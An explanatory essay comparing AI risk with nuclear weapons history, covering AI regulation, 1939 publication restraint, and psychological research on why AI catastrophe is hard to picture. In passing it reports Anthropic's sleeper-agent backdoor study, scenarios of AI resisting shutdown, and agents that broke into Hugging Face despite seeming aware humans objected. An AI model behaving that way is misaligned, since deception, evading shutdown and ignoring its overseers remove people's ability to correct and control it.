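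Secret data centres may be a bigger worry than missing chips. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Countries that cheated built secret facilities instead. An AI inspectorate would likewise have to look for undeclared data centres, with help from satellites, electricity records and intelligence agencies.

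The AI calculation is less reliable than the nuclear one for two reasons. First, the figure of 800 chips is temporary, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today. If new chips are five times as fast, 160 will be enough. If better methods also halve the computing power needed for the same ability, 80 will be enough, and the legal threshold will be out of date. Second, the EU's threshold is a convenient proxy for capability. Nobody has shown that a model becomes catastrophic at 10^25 operations, and many models above that level are in ordinary use.

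Weights are the most dangerous thing to lose and the hardest to keep track of. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kilograms less, but copying weights leaves the developer's own copy in place, so an annual stocktaking would not reveal the theft. Guards, encryption and limits on who can open the file may still prevent one.

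### Nuclear institutions and their AI counterparts

The EU's AI Act comes closest to nuclear regulation in legal force. A developer whose model passes the threshold has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need a licence before they train a model. The Act also exempts AI systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whereas the IAEA's inspectors exist largely to detect military uses of nuclear technology.

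The American arrangement is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

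Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel's purpose is similar to that of the 1963 hotline. A hotline is useful even between governments that agree on little else, because they only have to talk, but it does not limit what either side builds.

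| Function | Nuclear institution | Nearest AI counterpart, December 2026 | Is the AI counterpart binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | National regulators license reactors before they operate | Developers notify the European Commission about models above the threshold, but need no licence | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors measure material and visit sites | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | Yes, for models on the EU market |
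| Audit | Operators keep accounts of nuclear material, which the IAEA checks | Companies promise an external auditor under the White House accord | No |
| Incident reporting | A 1986 convention requires states to report accidents that could affect other countries | Developers report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Crisis channel | The Washington-Moscow hotline, agreed in 1963 | The US-China channel for AI incidents | No treaty requires its use |

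The binding AI counterparts to nuclear controls are all European, while most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A company that wants European customers has to comply with EU rules, which gives the EU some influence over American models. The EU has much less influence over a model that a government or company keeps for its own use.

### The makers' responsibility

AI executives have more freedom than Oppenheimer had, so the period before the Manhattan Project is a better guide to their responsibility than Los Alamos. In early 1939, the physicists could still decide what to publish.

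Leo Szilard had kept his idea of the nuclear chain reaction largely to himself since 1933. When news of fission became public in January 1939, he expected other physicists to see that a bomb might be possible, and tried to persuade them to keep quiet. Enrico Fermi eventually agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. On 29 April, officials in Germany held a secret meeting on fission. Ord concludes that nobody could have contained the news after the French papers.

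Szilard had more success later. He stopped Fermi from publishing his work on graphite, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. The American government then began to block such publications systematically. Voluntary restraint kept some findings out of print, but secrecy became dependable only when the government enforced it.

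Individuals also sped up the bomb's development. By 1941 British scientists had sent the Americans a report explaining that a bomb was feasible, and heard nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States and found that the head of the American committee had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence about it directly, and the two helped persuade Washington to commit to the project. His trip may have brought the bomb forward considerably.

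AI developers are in a similar position to the physicists of 1939, except that far more money depends on their decisions. When Amodei asked rival companies to agree on a slower pace, he was seeking the kind of voluntary restraint that Szilard had wanted from Fermi and Joliot-Curie. As in 1939, one refusal could defeat the purpose. Amodei seems to have understood this, since by November he was asking for legislation.

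## Why was it hard to picture how AI could do such harm?

Nobody had ever seen AI cause a catastrophe, and the people who feared one disagreed about how it would happen. The atomic bomb was once just as hard to picture, but by 1940, five years before one existed, two physicists could tell a government roughly how it would work and what it would do to a city. Nobody has managed to write an equivalent description for advanced AI.

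### How people came to picture the bomb

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". This was a reasonable view at the time. Physicists could split atoms by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

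The day after the speech, Leo Szilard read about it and thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split an atom that then released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and the reaction would keep growing by itself. Szilard did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. He patented the idea anyway and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 the War Office answered that it saw no reason to, though the Admiralty agreed the following year. The War Office's answer was understandable, since Szilard did not yet know how to make the weapon he wanted kept secret.

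Uranium turned out to be the missing element. Chemists in Berlin split it in December 1938, and within months several laboratories had confirmed that the splitting released spare neutrons. Governments still could not tell whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls addressed this in a March 1940 memorandum. Their estimate of the uranium needed was much too low, but they described the bomb's effects in terms any official could follow. They expected the blast to destroy the centre of a big city and the radiation to go on killing people afterwards. They knew of no shelters that would protect people on a large scale, and thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one.

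The public learned about the bomb from Hiroshima. Nobody has fought an all-out nuclear war, but people can imagine one by picturing the same destruction in many cities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, could affect public opinion. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of adults had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

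Teachers also tied the nuclear threat to familiar places, which they had never done with AI. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist remembers hiding under a school desk while teachers explained that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to hit the principal's car. The columnist asked a chatbot for AI scenarios and found some "scarily plausible", but was not yet convinced by the warnings.

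### Two chains of cause and effect

A physicist can explain the principle of a fission bomb with a little arithmetic. In a simplified model, each atom that splits causes two more to split. After 80 rounds, about 1.2 × 10^24 atoms have split, which is roughly half a kilogram of uranium. This takes less than a millionth of a second and releases as much energy as about 9,000 tons of TNT, more than half the estimated yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

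The usual account of losing control of AI also involves a series of steps. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (Broad and Metz, 2026) describes the fear that companies will give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to the internet, power grids, stock markets and weapons. The systems could then cause trouble in unexpected ways, and future ones might resist being shut down.

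| Fission bomb | How people found out | Loss of control of AI | What people know so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutron splits a uranium atom | Experiments in 1938 and 1939 | A developer builds a system far more capable than people | Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will |
| The atom releases more neutrons | Measurements in 1939 | Its owners give it tools and access to important systems | Companies already do this with weaker systems |
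| In enough uranium, the reaction grows | Calculations from 1940, and later experiments | It pursues a goal that nobody intended | Weaker systems have done this in tests and in a few real incidents |
| The bomb explodes | A test in July 1945 | People fail to notice, or cannot stop it | Companies can still shut down today's systems |

Much of the disagreement about AI comes from multiplying uncertain probabilities. If someone gives each of the four AI steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. At 80 percent a step it is 41 percent, and at 20 percent a step it is 0.16 percent. Two people can agree that every step is possible and still give answers about 250 times apart. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the right ones, and they cover a single route to disaster.

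The steps described in warnings about AI also end earlier than those in warnings about nuclear weapons. They stop when a system escapes control, which still leaves someone to explain what it would do next to harm people, while nobody needs to explain how a bomb exploding over a city kills them.

### The missing demonstration

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima. That June, a group of its scientists, including Szilard, had asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives from other countries. The government refused, but it could have held such a demonstration.

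Nobody can safely demonstrate loss of control, because letting a superintelligence escape would cause the disaster the demonstration was meant to warn about. Misuse is also hard to demonstrate, because no responsible scientist would release an engineered virus to prove that AI can help make one.

Researchers can demonstrate only parts of the danger. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger set off unwanted behaviour. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and in the largest models one method made the deception harder to detect. But the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment did not show that models develop secret plans on their own. Tom's Guide also points out that no current system has shown the whole sequence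 in real-world use, from foreseeing a shutdown to gathering its own resources and making itself hard to turn off.

The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was closer to a public demonstration because the victim was a real company. But most people could not see any damage, and it looked nothing like the end of the world.

Stuart Russell, like Jeremie and Edouard Harris, thought governments might not act until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl happened, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech*. He wanted governments to license AI before then, as they license aircraft and medicines. Such a disaster would make the danger easier to picture, though people might then picture only that kind of accident.

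### No agreed scenario

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, people asked him how. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining it, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him and describes the better-known possibilities. AI could help start a nuclear war or create a new disease. An AI system could remove people who get in the way of its goal. A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, which might kill people without ending humanity.

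These scenarios have different causes and call for different precautions. In the bioweapon scenario that the article takes from the research organisation RAND, people plan and carry out the attack, so screening orders for synthetic genes would help, though it would do nothing about a swarm of agents on the internet. RAND's researchers also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in command systems. They thought this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

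Russell gave AFP some specific possibilities, such as an AI using robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hacking early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. But he argued that people should not expect to foresee the method. If chimpanzees were asked how humans could wipe them out, he said, they "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers".

Russell compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a grandmaster. A beginner can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows that grandmasters exist and has probably seen them win, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with people. The comparison shows why detailed forecasts of a superintelligence's actions would be unreliable, but it doesn't help in judging whether one will exist.

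CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a column by a professor who finds this kind of argument annoying, ranks five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise. The professor thinks the vaguest are also the least likely. The first is "We'll never know." The second is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the whole planet into them. The professor objects that intelligence is not the same as power, since paper clip factories need planning permission and people would fight them in court. The third is bioweapons, which the column treats as a more concrete risk because researchers at Stanford had used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory made from the genetic sequences.

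The objection about planning permission is strong if a very clever AI merely runs a company, but weaker if the AI can hack or deceive the officials who enforce the rules. Still, the professor is right that many accounts go straight from "the AI is much cleverer than us" to "everyone is dead" without explaining the steps between.

Frisch and Peierls had only one bomb to explain, but people who warn about AI have to decide whether to describe a specific way it could do harm. Listeners have nothing to picture if they don't, but if they describe one in detail, a critic can find a weak step, and listeners may then dismiss the whole danger.

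### The helpful chatbot

Most people know AI as something that answers questions. The Tom's Guide writer's mother texted to ask why a researcher would say such a thing, and the writer observed that many users "can't imagine a 'chatbot killing us'". They have good reason, because when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user corrects it or closes the window.

The more serious warnings are about AI agents, which can work for hours or days, running code, spending money and communicating with other systems. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner sees none of this. The same model may power both the chatbot and the agent, which makes the difference harder to notice.

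People also got a misleading picture of radioactivity from familiar products. In the 1920s, they wore watches with glowing radium dials, and some drank radioactive tonics for their health, but using these products gave them no idea what a nuclear chain reaction could do to a city.

Even specialists disagree about whether AI is something people use or something that could act against them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published research or work experience in AI. He found two clusters of belief, which he called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Some 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

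Respondents who knew little about AI safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse could also be true, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how to control it. Only about 10 percent of the people he invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

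### Pictures from the films

Fiction once made a technological danger easier to see. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Szilard read it in 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction. He later said he had wanted his patent kept secret because he knew from reading Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

Films about AI have been less helpful. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* gave people a ready-made idea of losing control, but presented it through killer robots and charismatic heroes. They think audiences came to associate an AI takeover with supervillains instead of policy. Field also blames "cartoonish" versions of the argument. When he asked experts about the main misconceptions, one mentioned the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies".

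Films about AI usually get the motive wrong. Researchers who fear loss of control mostly imagine a system that harms people because they are in the way of its goal. It wouldn't need hatred, consciousness or a metal body. Bostrom used his paper clip example to try to convey this, but the example is so odd that it is itself hard to take seriously. The NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel admitted on air that it "sounds kind of silly".

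Another possible reason is that saying an AI system "thinks" or "decides" misleads people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Some participants read articles that described AI in human terms, and others read the same articles with those terms removed. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The experiment lasted one session, so it cannot rule out a slow effect from years of such language or such films.

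### Is the danger abstract because it is unproven?

Some experts say the warnings sound abstract simply because nobody has shown that the proposed mechanism works. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND says that people present predictions of extinction as forecasts when they are really "prophecies", and that every one relies on untestable assumptions about the events that would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They did not rule out extinction, but they concluded that all three would require human action and that anyone trying to kill everybody would face serious obstacles.

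Others were blunter. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that percentages for doom were "absolutely unscientific". Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that he was far more worried about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reported that one MIT Technology Review writer saw no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone, while another was more cautious.

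Sceptics are right that percentages for the risk from AI are personal judgements that nobody can check. For example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade.

A danger can be real before anyone can prove it. Between 1933 and 1938, Szilard did not know which element could sustain the chain reaction he feared, and a sceptic could have said that his fear rested on an untestable assumption. People remember Szilard because his idea came true, but most alarming ideas with a missing step never do.

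Some of the steps by which AI could cause harm became less hypothetical in 2026. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) compared the agents that broke into Hugging Face with the AI in the paper clip story. The agents pursued their task single-mindedly even though they seemed aware that humans did not want them to break in. The Los Angeles Times columnist argued that in such incidents the human handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Both accounts can be true, and human error doesn't refute the people who fear loss of control, because careless supervision is one of the steps they have been warning about.

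None of this explains how a break-in could lead to extinction, and Vermeer's criticism is still strongest on that point. Many specialists seem to fall between the two camps. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

### An evening at Harvard

If the danger is hard to picture mainly because people have never heard the argument, an hour of explanation should make a difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker. He wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could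 cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps chatbots understand human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one afterwards and 6 a lower one.

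The people who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Higher afterwards | Unchanged | Lower afterwards | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

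The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. The groups are small. The 60 percent in the top row represents nine people, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Before the talk, familiarity made no significant difference to people's answers, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

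This audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to almost the same question was 5 percent, a tenth of this audience's median before Soares spoke. People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably easier to convince than people who don't. Some may also have felt obliged to give a higher answer after listening to him, although their answers were anonymous.

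The survey had no control group. Newcomers to any subject tend to hold their opinions less firmly, so a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same fifteen people in the other direction. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, which he and Kestin tried to offset by including counterarguments in the conversation. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The survey also measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not whether they could picture one, and someone can accept the argument for a catastrophe without having any idea what it would look like.

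### Do detailed scenarios change minds?

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published in 2025. It describes how companies might automate AI research within a few years, and in one of its endings AI kills humanity with a bioweapon. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the scenario won media attention but felt unrealistic to the public because people have a poor sense of how quickly exponential growth adds up. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test how readers respond to the scenario.

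Experiments on other warnings show that a short text can change what people say about AI. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one frightening, one hopeful and one mixed. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the effect. Johanna urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between them could explain part of the result.

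Her experiment compared tones, whereas Field's came closer to comparing a vivid scenario with a plain argument. He randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a summary of the risk by Russell, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* news story that did not mention extinction. Field chose Aschenbrenner's text because it was a vivid, emotional story about the near future. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though the experts found Russell's the most convincing. One expert complained that a reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

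Field's experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. They were also specialists, many of whom had presumably made up their minds already, so the results don't show that vivid stories have no effect on the general public.

Besides their experiment on wording, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a set of articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which said that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues only compared these readers' answers before and after reading, and the questions about loss of control differed between the two, which makes a change harder to detect. Still, people can evidently finish such articles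 with a worse opinion of AI and no clearer belief that it could escape control.

A warning can also persuade people without making them want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. This result fits the strategy they favour, which is to campaign on everyday harms. Other studies point to similar limits. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that emotional letters from imagined future people did not increase engagement with climate change. A randomised survey described by UC Merced found that telling Americans human-level AI was imminent barely changed their views on automation.

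Dramatic warnings about AI do not seem to crowd out concern about its present problems. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Swiss research initiative. People remained highly concerned about AI's current harms even after reading doomsday warnings.

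None of these experiments compared a full scenario such as *AI 2027* with a short summary of the same argument. That comparison would show whether the detail helps people take the danger seriously or only gives them more steps to doubt.

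## Why do people respond weakly to dangers they have not experienced?

Psychologists have offered several explanations, some much better supported than others. People tend to mistake what is easy to remember for what is common, and they badly underestimate exponential growth. But the popular idea that people think abstractly about anything far away, known as psychological distance, did poorly in a very large test published in 2025. It seems to be the only one of these explanations that researchers have tested in a direct experiment on AI, and that experiment was about jobs rather than extinction. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed the other explanations from research on other subjects. Nuclear power doesn't fit these explanations well either, because it frightened many people who had never been near an accident.

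### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something is memorable for another reason.

In one study, 152 people were asked whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". In another study, people listened to a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the list contained more names of the sex with the more famous names.

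The letter result held up in a 2016 repeat with about 2,900 people, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications. A related claim has weaker support. Some psychologists argued that the feeling of difficulty lowers people's estimates, so that someone who struggles to list twelve examples of a thing will think it rarer than someone who easily lists six. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the habit of publishing successes and shelving failures, can account for all 200 significant results in favour of this effect. The one replication that registered its plan in advance did not support the effect.

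Both claims matter for AI, because people have no past AI catastrophe to remember and find one difficult to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, as this one does, people make up stories leading from the present to the event, and treat it as impossible or very unlikely if they cannot think of a reasonable story. This fits the complaint that nobody could explain how AI would kill everyone. But Tversky and Kahneman did not test the idea. Their ten studies all used questions with a correct answer, and they offered only illustrations for unique events, such as a reader who thinks an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one.

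They also suggested that people imagine only simple stories in which few things change, and that chess players expect less initiative from their opponents than from themselves. A person picturing a struggle with an AI system may make the same mistake and imagine that the system would do nothing while its operators looked for a way to turn it off.

Availability can also make people too worried. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people preoccupied with a disaster may overestimate its likelihood because it comes to mind easily. Safety researchers who think about AI catastrophes all day could easily make this mistake. The theory is therefore a reason to distrust both the public's calm and the specialists' alarm, and we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth.

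### Floods, news and personal experience

Flooding provides better evidence about real behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman quoted a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst recent flood as the largest they needed to worry about. In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher reported that American flood insurance purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to their old level. Purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, though only by about a third as much.

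If people judge AI the way they judge floods, they will expect its worst failures to resemble the ones they have already experienced. For most users, that means a wrong answer, or perhaps a scam call with a cloned voice. This is an inference from floods, and the comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that bigger floods can happen, but not that worse AI failures can.

Internet searches offer some indirect evidence about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. The researchers think parents could easily imagine such a death and relate it to their own families. That is plausible, but searches measure curiosity,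 not how likely people think something is, and the heavy press coverage alone could have caused the increase.

Press coverage distorts people's judgements less simply than many textbooks claim. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people died each year from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, perhaps because newspapers overreported them. The newspapers they examined reported murder 9.6 times as often as suicide, although murder was less common.

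Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed these data along with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American participants showed a reliable bias of the same kind. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among their own acquaintances than on the news. If the same is true of AI, people could stay fairly calm despite a great deal of alarming coverage, because they don't know anyone who has been harmed by a rogue AI system. However, Pachur did not study AI, and the three samples were small (45 to 85 people each).

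### Psychological distance

Of these explanations, psychological distance seems to fit AI best. *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes distance from oneself, here and now. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or place, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, they might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about what to wear if the wedding is tomorrow. Superintelligence is in the future, uncertain, and being built in laboratories that few people have visited, so the theory predicts that warnings about it will seem abstract.

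Hundreds of published experiments appeared to support the theory. Then Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested its basic claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants read about actions and chose either a concrete or an abstract description of each one. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. Some participants imagined the actions happening tomorrow and others next year. Three parallel experiments varied place, social closeness and likelihood instead of time.

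The table gives the results as standardised differences, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A positive number means people chose more abstract descriptions when something was distant, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Earlier study | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No single study repeated | 0.03 |
| Social closeness | No single study repeated | −0.27 |

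Time had a tiny effect in the predicted direction. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than people who imagined tomorrow. The effects of place and likelihood were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Social closeness had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how flattering the descriptions sounded. The abstract ones sounded more flattering, and people preferred flattering descriptions of someone close to them. The participants had understood the distances well enough, since they rated next year as much further away than tomorrow.

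A study would need nearly 5,000 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the one for time, while the typical earlier experiment had 70. Many of the earlier positive results were therefore probably due to luck or selective publication.

Calderon and colleagues used only one measure of abstract thinking, and most of their participants were young women. They also tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract, not whether people care less about distant dangers, which could be true for a different reason. Still, we cannot currently rely much on the theory to explain why warnings about AI felt abstract.

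UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a direct test of whether AI's threat to jobs worries people more when it seems closer in time. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no date. Only the group told 2060 was significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the group without a date.

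Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, people who issue warnings can make a danger less credible by saying it is closer. But the result doesn't prove that a distant date frightens people more, because one group can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when the two differ little. When Menon and Zhang combined the three dates, they found a modest increase in worry. Extinction might also produce a different pattern from unemployment, which most adults have experienced or seen up close.

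DIZH reports that in three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people worried more about AI's present harms than about its possible future threat to humanity. This fits the idea that distant dangers worry people less, but present harms are also better documented, and people could reasonably worry more about them for that reason alone.

Research on climate change gives another reason not to assume that people see a danger as remote. Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found that most people already thought climate change was happening now and affecting places near them. Campaigners had for years assumed that people saw it as a problem for polar bears and future generations, and had tried to make it feel closer. The review also found mixed evidence that feeling distant from climate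 change makes people less willing to act. AI could be different, because almost everyone has experienced a heatwave but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Even so, the claim that the public sees AI catastrophe as remote should be tested by asking people.

### Birds, refugees and the last 20 percent

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for concern to grow little, or not at all, as the number of victims grows. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people told of a hundred times as many deaths offered only a tenth more.

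People who cite the experiment usually leave out its weaknesses. Exxon, which was facing huge claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for it and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The questionnaire also described the three death tolls as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of all the birds, so anyone who cared about the survival of the species would have seen little difference between them. Later surveys often found that people would pay more to prevent greater damage, though seldom in proportion.

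People can value the same number of lives less when those lives are a smaller share of a larger total, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic called psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked students to judge programmes that would save 4,500 people in a refugee camp by providing clean water. The students valued a programme more highly if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

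In a charity experiment that Slovic and colleagues published in 2007, people gave more than twice as much ($2.38 against $1.14) when they read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, as when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. However, when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023, they found no such difference.

These studies are often used to explain why "eight billion people could die" moves so few listeners. The charity experiment would support this explanation, since the warning names no one, but it is the one that failed to replicate. The refugee experiment points the other way, because if people respond to the proportion of people affected rather than the number, the threat of extinction should affect them strongly. No experiment seems to have varied the number of people threatened by AI to see whether concern changes, so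 this explanation remains an inference.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked a more precise question, which they took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It involves three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. The question is whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

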